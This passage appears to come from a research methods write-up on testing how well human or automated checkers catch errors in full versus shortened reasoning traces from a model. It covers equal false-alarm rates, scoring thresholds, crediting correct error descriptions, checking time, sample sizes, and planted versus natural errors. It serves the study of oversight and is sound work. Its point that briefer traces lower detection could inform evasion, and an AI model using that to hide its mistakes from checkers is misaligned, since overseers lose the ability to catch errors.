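| Full, without rechecking | the four lines |
| Results only | 20, 60, 8, 68 |
| Merged | 60 + 8 = 68 |
| Answer only | 68 |

Editing keeps the answers, and therefore accuracy, the same in every version. Asking a model to solve the problems again more briefly would change both the answers and the mistakes. Some of the errors should leave the final answer correct, as in the manatee problem, because a checker can catch errors that change the answer just by solving the problem. No checker should see two versions of the same solution.

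The false alarm rate has to be the same for every version. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the errors in full solutions and 75% in merged ones, but its false alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%. The 5-point drop understates the loss, because the checker caught some of the errors in merged solutions just by rejecting more solutions. To keep the rates equal, the team can ask the checker for a score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no, and choose a threshold for each version that flags 5% of correct solutions. It should set the thresholds on one group of problems and measure detection on another. At the stricter threshold, detection on the merged solutions might be only 50%.

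A checker that guesses which line contains the mistake will be right a quarter of the time in a four-line trace and every time in a one-line trace. The team should therefore ask checkers what the mistake is, and give credit only for an answer such as "it taxed the original price". Checkers should also be allowed to say that the text doesn't give them enough to decide, and the team should count those replies separately.

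The team should record how long checking takes without imposing a short time limit. Suppose people catch 80% of errors in four minutes per solution with the full trace, and 60% in two minutes with a shorter one. If every solution is faulty, they find 12 errors per hour with the full trace and 18 with the shorter one. The shorter trace may be the better choice when there are too many solutions to read, but not when each missed error does serious harm.

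The team would need about 135 faulty solutions per version to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 65%. It would need more correct solutions, because even with 400, a measured false alarm rate of 5% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Automated checkers can handle this many, but with human checkers it may be more practical to compare only two versions.

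Planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. In Mukherjee and colleagues' study, GPT-4o read all the earlier text and labelled 75.3% of steps correctly in grade-school solutions with planted errors, compared with 53.8% in solutions that Llama-3.1-8B had got wrong by itself. The team should therefore include natural errors that experts have located. It could also compare the unedited traces from problems that its model got wrong both before and after training for brevity. The mistakes would not match exactly, but this comparison would include cases where the trained model itself leaves out inferences, and edited solutions can only imitate those omissions.
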